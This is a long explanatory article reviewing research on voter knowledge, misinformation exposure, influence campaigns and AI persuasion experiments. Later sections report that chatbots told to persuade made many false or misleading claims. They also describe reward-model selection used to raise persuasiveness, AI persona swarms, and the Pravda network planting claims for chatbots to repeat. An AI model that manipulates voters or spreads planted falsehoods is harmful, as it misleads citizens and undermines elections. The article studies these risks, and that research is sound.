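The shark result is disputed. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall studied fatal shark attacks and presidential elections across American history and found little evidence that attacks reduced incumbents' votes. They also argued that the New Jersey result depended on questionable choices in the analysis. Achen and Bartels stood by their finding. A single death elsewhere isn't very comparable to a week of attacks that ruined a holiday season, but one season in one state is also very weak evidence about voters in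 general.

Experiments support the broader criticism more firmly. In research covered by Political Wire's *Study Finds Voters Can't Accurately Assess Politicians* (2012), people misjudged incumbents even when researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them the information they needed. Politicians could benefit by taking credit for good news they hadn't caused, or by encouraging voters to think about the present instead of the whole term.

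Retrospective voting can still be useful despite these problems. Suppose a government has a 60% chance of re-election if it governs well and a 45% chance if it governs badly, with droughts and other luck accounting for the rest. It has a strong reason to govern well, even though voters will sometimes punish it for things it didn't cause. Punishing a government after a disaster can also be reasonable, since a drought may show how well the government had prepared. The incentive to govern well is weakest when the damage appears after the next election or when voters can't tell who caused it.

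### Weighted votes or many minds

The philosopher Jason Brennan concludes that democracies should consider giving more power to people who know more. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury. A defendant has a right to a competent jury because its verdict will be imposed by force, and he argues that citizens have a similar claim to a competent electorate. The options he discusses include giving extra votes to people who pass a test. Another is to have everybody vote and take a short quiz, then estimate how the same public would have voted if fully informed. This calculation of information effects would decide the election.

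Extra votes for the well informed would go disproportionately to groups that already have more power, since political knowledge closely follows social advantage. Estimating how people would vote if they were informed corrects for differences in who is informed, but the winner would then depend on the choice of quiz questions and statistical model, and the government of the day would have a strong reason to interfere with both. Knowledge doesn't guarantee fairness either. In the experiments by Prior and colleagues, the most knowledgeable partisans gave the most biased answers when they had no incentive to be accurate.

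*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* concludes instead that the modern state does too much for voters to follow. A smaller state would give them less to monitor, but the remaining decisions would not necessarily be easier to judge. Whether to shrink the state is itself one of the main things voters disagree about.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Brennan. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large and varied group can make better decisions than a small group of able people who think alike, because its members notice different things and make different mistakes. Suppose the true cost of a project is 100, and two people estimate it at 80 and 130. They are wrong by 20 and 30, but their average is 105, wrong by only 5. Two experts who both said 115 would each be closer than either of them, but the experts' average would still be wrong by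 15.

Variety helps here because one person guessed too low and the other too high. If both had guessed too high, their average would have been too high as well, and Brennan argues that voters' errors are systematic in this way. Landemore also relies on discussion, in which one person's good idea can persuade the rest. Discussion works better in an assembly than among millions of voters who never meet. Bartels's estimates partly support both Brennan and Landemore, because averaging removed much of the error in presidential elections but left a bias towards incumbents.

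### When ignorant voters can still exert control

An electorate may be able to control its government on one issue and not on another, such as petrol prices but not the regulation of AI. Voters who know little have the best chance when:

- They can feel the results of a policy before the next election, and can tell which officeholders were responsible.
- Their mistakes are varied enough to cancel out, so that most people don't depend on the same misleading source.
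- They can see who is behind an endorsement or advertisement, and know enough about that group's interests to interpret it.
- The parties offer different policies on the issue, and voters know roughly which party stands for what.
- Some people follow the issue closely, share the interests of the wider public, and can raise the alarm when the government acts against them.
- A new government can repair the damage, since voting on results can only punish a mistake after somebody has made it.

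## How much do false news and influence campaigns change beliefs?

False news strengthens some false beliefs, mainly among people already inclined to hold them, but researchers have found little sign that it changes many votes. Influence operations are organised, usually covert attempts to shape opinion in a target population. The best studied is Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election, and researchers have found little sign that it changed many votes either. However, several of these studies could have missed an effect large enough to matter in a close election.

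Deliberate deception is a particular problem for the idea that voters' mistakes cancel out, because it pushes everyone it fools in the same direction. But a false claim can change an election only if somebody produces it, people see it, some of them believe it, and some of those believers act differently as a result.

A false story can reach millions of people but change few votes, so readers may learn almost nothing about an election result from an accurate headline about the story's reach. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false story appears in 10 million people's feeds. If 5% of them notice it and 2% of those believe it, it has convinced 10,000 people. If nine in ten of them already supported the candidate it favours, that leaves only 1,000 people whose votes it could change.

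### Who sees false news

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and tracked 16,442 of the accounts from August to early December 2016. It identified 300 websites in these users' feeds that looked like news outlets but lacked the usual editorial checks. Links to these sites made up 5% of the political links in the feeds.

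Few people's exposure was close to that average. About 1% of the accounts, or 164 people, received 80% of the links to fake news sites. About 16 accounts posted 80% of the fake news links that the whole sample shared, and the researchers suspected that many of these accounts were partly automated. For the 99% of people outside the top 1% of recipients, an average of 1.2% of political links came from fake news sites. If people look at about 5% of what appears in their feeds, a typical person in this 99% saw around ten fake news links in the last month of the campaign.

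Web browsing shows a similar pattern. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler recorded the pages that 2,525 Americans opened in the weeks around the election. An estimated 44% of adults visited at least one of 490 untrustworthy websites, and articles on those sites made up about 6% of the news articles people read online. The fifth of people whose news reading was most conservative made 62% of the visits. Of 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker had debunked, only three also read the fact-check.

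In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) repeated the exercise four years later with 1,151 adults. Dahlke presented figures for 2024 at a conference that Bruns (2026) covered in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*.

| Untrustworthy websites | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who visited at least one | 44% | 26% | 16% |
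| Average visits among those people | 32 | 23 | More than in 2020 |
| Visits that came from Facebook | 15% | 6% | 3% |

The fall between 2016 and 2020 is probably real, because Moore and colleagues found fewer visitors to untrustworthy websites even though they also tracked phones and used a list of sites more than three times as long as the 2016 list. The fall was concentrated among people with liberal news diets, and exposure did not change significantly among the 10% of people with the most conservative diets. The 2024 results in *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* suggest that the audience is becoming more devoted as it shrinks.

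Fewer visits to untrustworthy websites don't prove that people see fewer falsehoods. False claims may have moved to other platforms or to private messaging services such as WhatsApp, and people can absorb them from a meme or headline without clicking (Stanford, 2023). Most Americans believe that visits to untrustworthy sites rose instead. In Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* (2025), 56% thought that a larger share of the public had visited them in 2024 than in 2020, and 8% thought that a smaller share had.

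People who visit unreliable sites are often looking for them. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* examined what people clicked on after searching the web. In one sample, people visited an unreliable site after 93% of searches for a particular unreliable site, compared with 0.3% of other searches.

### From seeing to believing

People who visit untrustworthy websites are more likely to hold false beliefs, but much of the difference arises because people choose sites that suit their existing views. *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs* (Dahlke and Hancock, 2025) tracked the browsing of 1,194 Americans around the 2020 election and then asked them who had won. Visitors to untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely to deny that Joe Biden had won. After the researchers adjusted for how likely each person was to visit such sites,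 the difference fell to 4.2%.

The adjusted figure was 12.6% for conservatives and about zero for liberals. Conservatives had a reason to want the claim to be true because their candidate had lost. Dahlke and Hancock did not assign anyone to visit the sites, so some unmeasured difference between visitors and non-visitors may remain. Their checks suggest it would have to be large to explain the result. The association also grew with the number of visits, as expected if the sites were affecting beliefs.

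A change in belief does not necessarily affect anything else. *“Fake news” may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims* (Guess, Lockett and colleagues, 2020) bases its conclusion on observational and experimental data. This resembles the finding that partisans can accept an unwelcome fact without changing their loyalties.

In five studies, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found that people who searched online for information about a false article could become more likely to believe it. In the last study, the researchers required one group to search Google before judging recent articles and recorded the search results. Few reliable pages may exist about a false story when it is new.

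### Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 campaign. Facebook estimated that the agency's content there could have reached 126 million people. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimated that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their timelines.

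They surveyed 1,496 Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election, and collected the posts that had appeared in their timelines. As with fake news, exposure was very uneven. About 15 people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents received an average of 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news outlets. More than half received no Russian posts in a typical week. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the influence campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

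Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more in their views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their voting. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and any of these. They estimated the effect on support for Trump at −0.18 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −1.15 to +0.78.

About 21% of adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of Twitter users, the top of that range, had switched from Clinton to Trump, and the effect was the same in every state, the margin across the whole electorate would have shifted by about 0.33 points in Trump's favor. He won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each. The shift is larger than his margin in Michigan, which he could have lost without losing the presidency, but less than half his margin in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

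This is fairly strong evidence that the Russian posts on Twitter did not elect Trump, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers did not control who saw the posts and the estimates depend heavily on a few people who saw very many of them. The result also doesn't apply to the rest of the Russian effort, such as the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues add that a campaign can succeed through the reaction to it. If years of argument about Russian interference made Americans doubt their elections, the campaign may have damaged trust without changing any votes.

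### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Experiments avoid the main weakness of these studies because researchers decide who sees what. During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta researchers to alter the company's Facebook and Instagram platforms for randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

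*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested a feed that showed the newest posts first instead of choosing posts by algorithm. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested a feed with fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. The reduction was about a third, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*. Another experiment, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, removed reshared posts. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested removing political advertisements, and Marginal Revolution's *New results on Facebook advertising* (2025) gives the main results.

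| Change | Length | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 3 months | More political and untrustworthy content; no measurable effect on political attitudes |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 3 months | No effect on polarization |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Less political news; no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions |
| No political advertisements | 6 weeks | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or the perceived legitimacy of the election |

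Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts. They offered $150 to a random 27% of these users to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and $25 to the rest to stay off for one week.

People who left Facebook became worse at telling real recent events from invented ones. The drop was nearly a fifth as large as the gap between college graduates and other people. Those who left also seemed slightly better at rejecting misinformation, such as the claim that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast, but this could be due to chance. Leaving Facebook therefore appears to reduce exposure to both real news and misinformation. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mostly online activities such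 as posting and signing petitions, but had almost no effect on turnout.

Leaving Facebook for six weeks did not significantly reduce polarization, but the estimated effect on affective polarization could still be large enough to matter. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations among people who left. According to a study cited by Allcott and colleagues, it has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978, so if the estimate is right, six weeks away reversed about a year and a half of growth. Leaving also appeared to lower Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points, which narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. That result may be due to chance, but an effect of that size would be enough to decide a close state.

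The participants were also unusual, since only about 1 in 530 of the 10.6 million users who were shown invitations ended up in the main analysis. And the experiment measured what happens when one person leaves Facebook while everybody else stays. That person still has friends who use Facebook and still follows news outlets that compete for attention on it, so the effect may be very different from what would happen if nobody had Facebook.

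### Is the harm overstated?

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that journalists and public intellectuals have overstated how much false and extreme content the average person sees, how far algorithms are to blame, and how much social media causes wider problems such as polarization. They think the evidence suggests that exposure is concentrated among a small fringe who seek such content out. On YouTube, for example, 6.3% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, and only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations led to such channels. When the far-right network Parler went offline in 2021, its users' total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because they moved to similar sites.

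They also complain that people quote large totals in public debate without saying what share of the whole those totals represent. The Russian content that may have reached 126 million people on Facebook made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Fake news sites account for 0.1% of Americans' media diet when television is included, compared with the 6% that Guess and colleagues found among online news articles. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

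Other researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate and cites another commentary, which argues that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than people think. That commentary appeared in *Nature*, as did the paper by Budak and colleagues. Berger (2024), a researcher on extremism, objects that the paper refutes only three very specific claims.

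Experiments lasting weeks or months are good evidence against large, quick effects, but they can't detect effects that build up over years. Someone who has used Facebook for a decade won't forget what they learned there after six weeks off it. Budak and colleagues accept that the total effect of social media on society, like that of television, probably can't be determined.

A small fringe can also do a lot of damage. One per cent of American adults is about 2.5 million people, and a few thousand are enough for a riot. Stanford's *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites* estimates that nearly 68 million Americans visited untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election, even after the fall since 2016. Budak and colleagues largely agree that the fringe matters. They want platforms to measure and report what their most exposed users see, because they think the risk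 of violence is greatest there. The average matters more for elections, because a fanatic has only one vote.

The most serious gap in most exposure studies is that they count visits to untrustworthy sources, and so miss political leaders' false claims when these are carried by ordinary news. When a reputable network broadcasts a speech in which a president makes a false claim, the viewer counts as having watched trustworthy news. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives the example of Trump's repeated false claim in 2024 that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. By October of that year, more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Politicians also send their followers to unreliable sites. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that, in one database, the share of Republican politicians' links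 that led to untrustworthy websites rose from 5.9% in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22, while the Democratic share stayed below 1%.

Budak and colleagues also call leaders and mainstream media a key route by which false claims reach a broad public. So the size of the fringe audience for fake news sites is a good guide to their influence, but it probably understates how many people political falsehoods reach.

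The evidence is also mostly Western. Untrustworthy sites made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. Budak and colleagues expect higher levels in countries with fewer reliable news outlets, partly because platforms do less there to limit false content. In 2020, only 13% of the time Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries other than the United States. The effects of using social media can also differ between countries. In an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who left Facebook came to think less of members of other groups. Better evidence may come slowly because platforms have been cutting researchers' access to data, particularly in the Global South, according to *Misinformed about misinformation*.

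### What cheap AI content has done so far

Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video on request, has made false content cheaper to produce. By October 2024, the company NewsGuard had identified 1,075 unreliable news sites generated by AI, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2024). But these sites accounted for only a small fraction of Americans' visits to untrustworthy websites around the 2024 election. More sites need not mean much more exposure to fake news. In Grinberg's data from 2016, seven sites accounted for more than half of all such exposure.

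Several documented attempts to influence elections with AI had no demonstrated effect on the result. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's Democratic primary. Biden won it easily, although his name was not on the ballot. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Some voters may have been fooled, but neither fake came close to deciding the election.

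OpenAI reported in October 2024 that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year and had seen no sign that its models were helping them build viral audiences. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and its evidence covers only the operations it detected.

An influence campaign can have serious consequences even without proof that it changed votes. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The campaign relied mainly on networks of accounts and influencers and did not depend on AI. The annulment was its largest proven effect, since the authorities published no estimate of how many votes it had moved.

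AI fakes can do harm without deceiving any voters. The Munich Security Conference reports that nonconsensual sexually explicit images and videos make up an estimated 90% of deepfakes, and that people use them to drive women and members of vulnerable groups out of politics. If such a video leads a candidate to withdraw, it changes who is on the ballot, even if everyone knows the video is fake.

### Fake personas and planted pages

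AI could affect beliefs more by imitating people than by producing more articles. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep consistent identities, coordinate and adapt to responses with little human supervision. Such accounts could join a community, behave like ordinary members for months and then make a fringe opinion look popular without having to win any arguments. They could also try to persuade people in one-to-one conversations.

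In 2016 the Russian accounts relied on real people to spread their posts. By election day, 75–80% of the exposures that Eady and colleagues recorded came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that respondents had chosen to follow. A convincing AI persona could itself become an account that people trust and follow. It would also be harder to study. Researchers measured the Russian campaign using lists of accounts that Twitter had identified, and they would mistake an undetected persona's posts for ordinary conversation.

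Schroeder and colleagues describe what the technology makes possible, and their paper does not measure an effect on any election.

Influence campaigns can also target chatbots. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. One suspected purpose is to get its claims into the text that chatbots learn from or find when they search the web. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of its tests.

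*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study published later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, found a much smaller problem. The chatbots it tested repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. Those references tended to appear in answers on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was known to promote, which may explain much of the difference. There is no good estimate of how many people believe planted claims because a chatbot repeated them. Chatbots also make mistakes about elections when no one has planted false information.

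### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Once people know that AI can make convincing fakes, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. In August 2024, Trump claimed that AI had generated a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and many other photographs and videos showed the crowd.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work in *The Liar's Dividend*, using survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of politicians' real scandals, sometimes followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. When people had read about the scandal, the claim won back some support and worked better than saying nothing or apologising. The claim mostly failed when people had seen a video of the scandal.

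The study came out in early 2024, before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may since have lost some of this protection. In *Disconnected from reality*, Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024) describe American voters struggling to tell what was AI-generated during that year's campaign, sometimes using flawed methods to check. Exaggerated warnings about fakes could make the problem worse, because a voter who thinks most of what she sees is false has little reason to believe a true report about her own side.

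## How far can AI move political opinions in conversation?

In experiments, a chatbot told to argue for a policy can move people's opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots move opinions of presidential candidates less, but still more than advertisements usually do. The effect on a real electorate would probably be far smaller, because few people have such conversations and much of the change fades within weeks.

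These chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can hold a conversation. Nearly all the research is on models told to persuade, although a chatbot may also influence people without being told to.

### What ordinary campaigning achieves

In a field experiment on campaigning, a campaign contacts some randomly chosen voters and leaves others alone, and researchers compare the two groups' choices. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine more, increasing the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

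They found two exceptions. Campaigns persuaded some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had invested heavily in finding people who might switch. Contact long before election day also had an immediate effect, but it tended to fade.

Advertisements have slightly more effect when researchers show them to people and ask for their opinions straight away. In 59 experiments by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, which *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses as a comparison, they typically shifted ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Opinions on policies move more easily. In one survey experiment, an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees charged to state residents.

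The fair comparison for a chatbot's effect on policy opinions in a survey is therefore the effect of an advertisement on the same policy in the same kind of survey. Comparing it with the zero effect that Kalla and Broockman found for candidates in real campaigns would be misleading.

### How the experiments work

Researchers first ask people how much they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign some participants to a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for one side. The control group usually chats with a model about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again, and in some studies they rate it a third time weeks later.

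The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final opinions. Suppose both groups start at 40, the persuasion group ends at 51 and the control group ends at 42. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the persuasion group's answers would have risen by 2 points without persuasion.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The leading companies' models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points.

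The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased this effect.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Selecting the most promising of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
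| Selecting the most promising of several replies, leading companies' models | +0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably of the same size | +3.5 |

The last three rows concern post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from general text. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training between August 2024 and March 2025, though outsiders don't know how. The newer version was considerably more persuasive, and the gain was larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

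For their own post-training, they also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a company's restrictions on its own chatbot would not stop a determined propagandist.

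No method of personalization added more than one point to the models' effect on people's opinions, much less than many people fear. The models received a person's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and in some versions also their age, gender and party.

This matches a smaller 2025 study by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues, *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, which found that tailoring a message added little to one good argument. It also found that turning the argument into a conversation added little, but conversation added more in Hackenburg's experiments, where a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation with it by about 9. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. Hackenburg's result deserves more weight because a difference of three points is easy to miss in a small study. Still, a single written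 message in Hackenburg's experiments had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

Part of the effect lasts. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

### More claims, more mistakes

Telling chatbots to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use storytelling, appeals to people's moral values or the other strategies in the study. Chatbots were also more persuasive in conditions where they made more factual claims, by an average of 0.3 points per additional claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

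Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Of all the claims, 81% counted as accurate. But for the newer version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised facts. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

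The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at first. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, and nearly seven of them (30%) would be false or misleading, compared with about one per conversation in the average condition.

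The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones was not associated with more persuasion. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. David Rand, one of the researchers, also argued in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. The inaccuracies may occur because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

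If so, persuasion and accuracy don't have to conflict. A campaign could check its chatbot's claims in advance and probably lose little persuasive power. But it would have little incentive to do so if voters couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones, and few people can check 20 claims during a conversation.

### Conversations about candidates

Candidate choice is a harder test of AI persuasion than opinions on the 707 issues, many of which people have hardly thought about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

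The conversations changed people's preferences in all three countries, more than video advertisements usually do. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, who talked to a chatbot for about six minutes, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Chatbots supporting Trump also moved Harris voters towards him. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

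Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that the results contradict the usual view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. The results are less surprising given Coppock's finding that people on both sides of an issue shift a little towards the evidence they see. A Trump voter who moves 3.9 points towards Harris will usually still prefer Trump.

The chatbots again relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of which were wrong. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in the models' knowledge, even when the models are instructed to stay truthful. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, but people exposed to propaganda don't always know that it is meant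 to persuade.

### Chatbots against advertisements

Newer models seem to persuade better than advertisements, although older ones did not. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with videos arguing for the same policies. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, about 5 of which remained five weeks later. In the second, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

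A year later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because the advertisement failed to load, so the researchers estimated its effect from their earlier study.

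The chatbots also had more time. The median conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the advertisements lasted a minute at most. The results therefore show that a conversation persuades better than a short advertisement, but not that it persuades better per minute of attention.

In November 2025 the researchers tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models. Each model argued against the participant's existing view.

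| Increase in people taking the chatbot's side (points) | Simple instruction to persuade | Instruction to use facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

These estimates have wide margins of error, but Claude also came first and Grok last on most measures in August. The instruction to use facts gave no advantage overall, and it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. Across individual conversations, chatbots were more persuasive when they suggested a concrete action, such as signing a petition, but not when they gave more sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a chatbot may have suggested a petition because the person already seemed to agree. Still, the results make it doubtful that using more facts is always the best way for an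 AI system to persuade.

The percentages in this table can't be compared with Hackenburg's points. Chen, Kalla and Le counted how many people ended up on the chatbot's side, so somebody who moved from "neutral" to "agree" counts as a full convert. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about an eighth of the scale's range, but raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points.

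### Chatbots against skilled people

Chatbots also persuade better than human experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

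| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI | 12.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

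The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 51 words and made it wait as long as a human would. Without those limits, it produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. This fits the idea that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, but shorter messages also leave less room for anything else that might persuade people. The AI's advantage may be smaller in speech, where people don't have to type.

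Changing someone's opinion also seems to be a different task from getting them to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and strategies that changed the most opinions did not gain the most signatures. In the second experiment, telling the chatbot to provide facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for gaining signatures.

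Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise its supporters than to convert its opponents. But signing a petition takes much less effort than voting, and the researchers did not measure turnout.

### From the laboratory to the electorate

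Participants in all these experiments were paid to discuss politics. A real campaign has to get voters to talk to its chatbot, so its average effect depends on how much a conversation changes people's opinions, what share of people have one, and how much of the change lasts until they vote.

Lin and colleagues found a 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters. If 5% of that group talked to the chatbot and a third of the effect lasted until election day, the average shift across the group would be 3.9 × 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.07 points on the 100-point scale. The 5% and the one-third are both assumptions, though the one-third matches what the follow-up surveys found after about a month.

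| Scenario | Share who talk to the chatbot | Share of effect that lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 5% | One third | 0.07 |
| Few people respond | 0.9% | One third | 0.01 |
| Conversations take place just before voting | 5% | All | 0.20 |
| Half the group talks to it | 50% | One third | 0.65 |
| Half the group talks to it just before voting | 50% | All | 1.95 |

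The 0.9% comes from a real recruitment attempt in which Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 users of Meta's platforms an advertisement offering a dollar for a conversation with a chatbot. Of those users, 73 wrote at least two messages.

Most people whose opinions move slightly don't change their vote, so a shift of 0.07 points on this scale doesn't mean that 0.07% of the group would switch candidates. If it did, and the group made up half the electorate, the margin between the candidates would change by about 0.07 percentage points. Michigan's margin in 2016, among the smallest of any state in recent presidential elections, was about 0.2 percentage points. The opposing campaign can also use a chatbot, which would cancel some of the effect unless one side had a much better model or reached more people.

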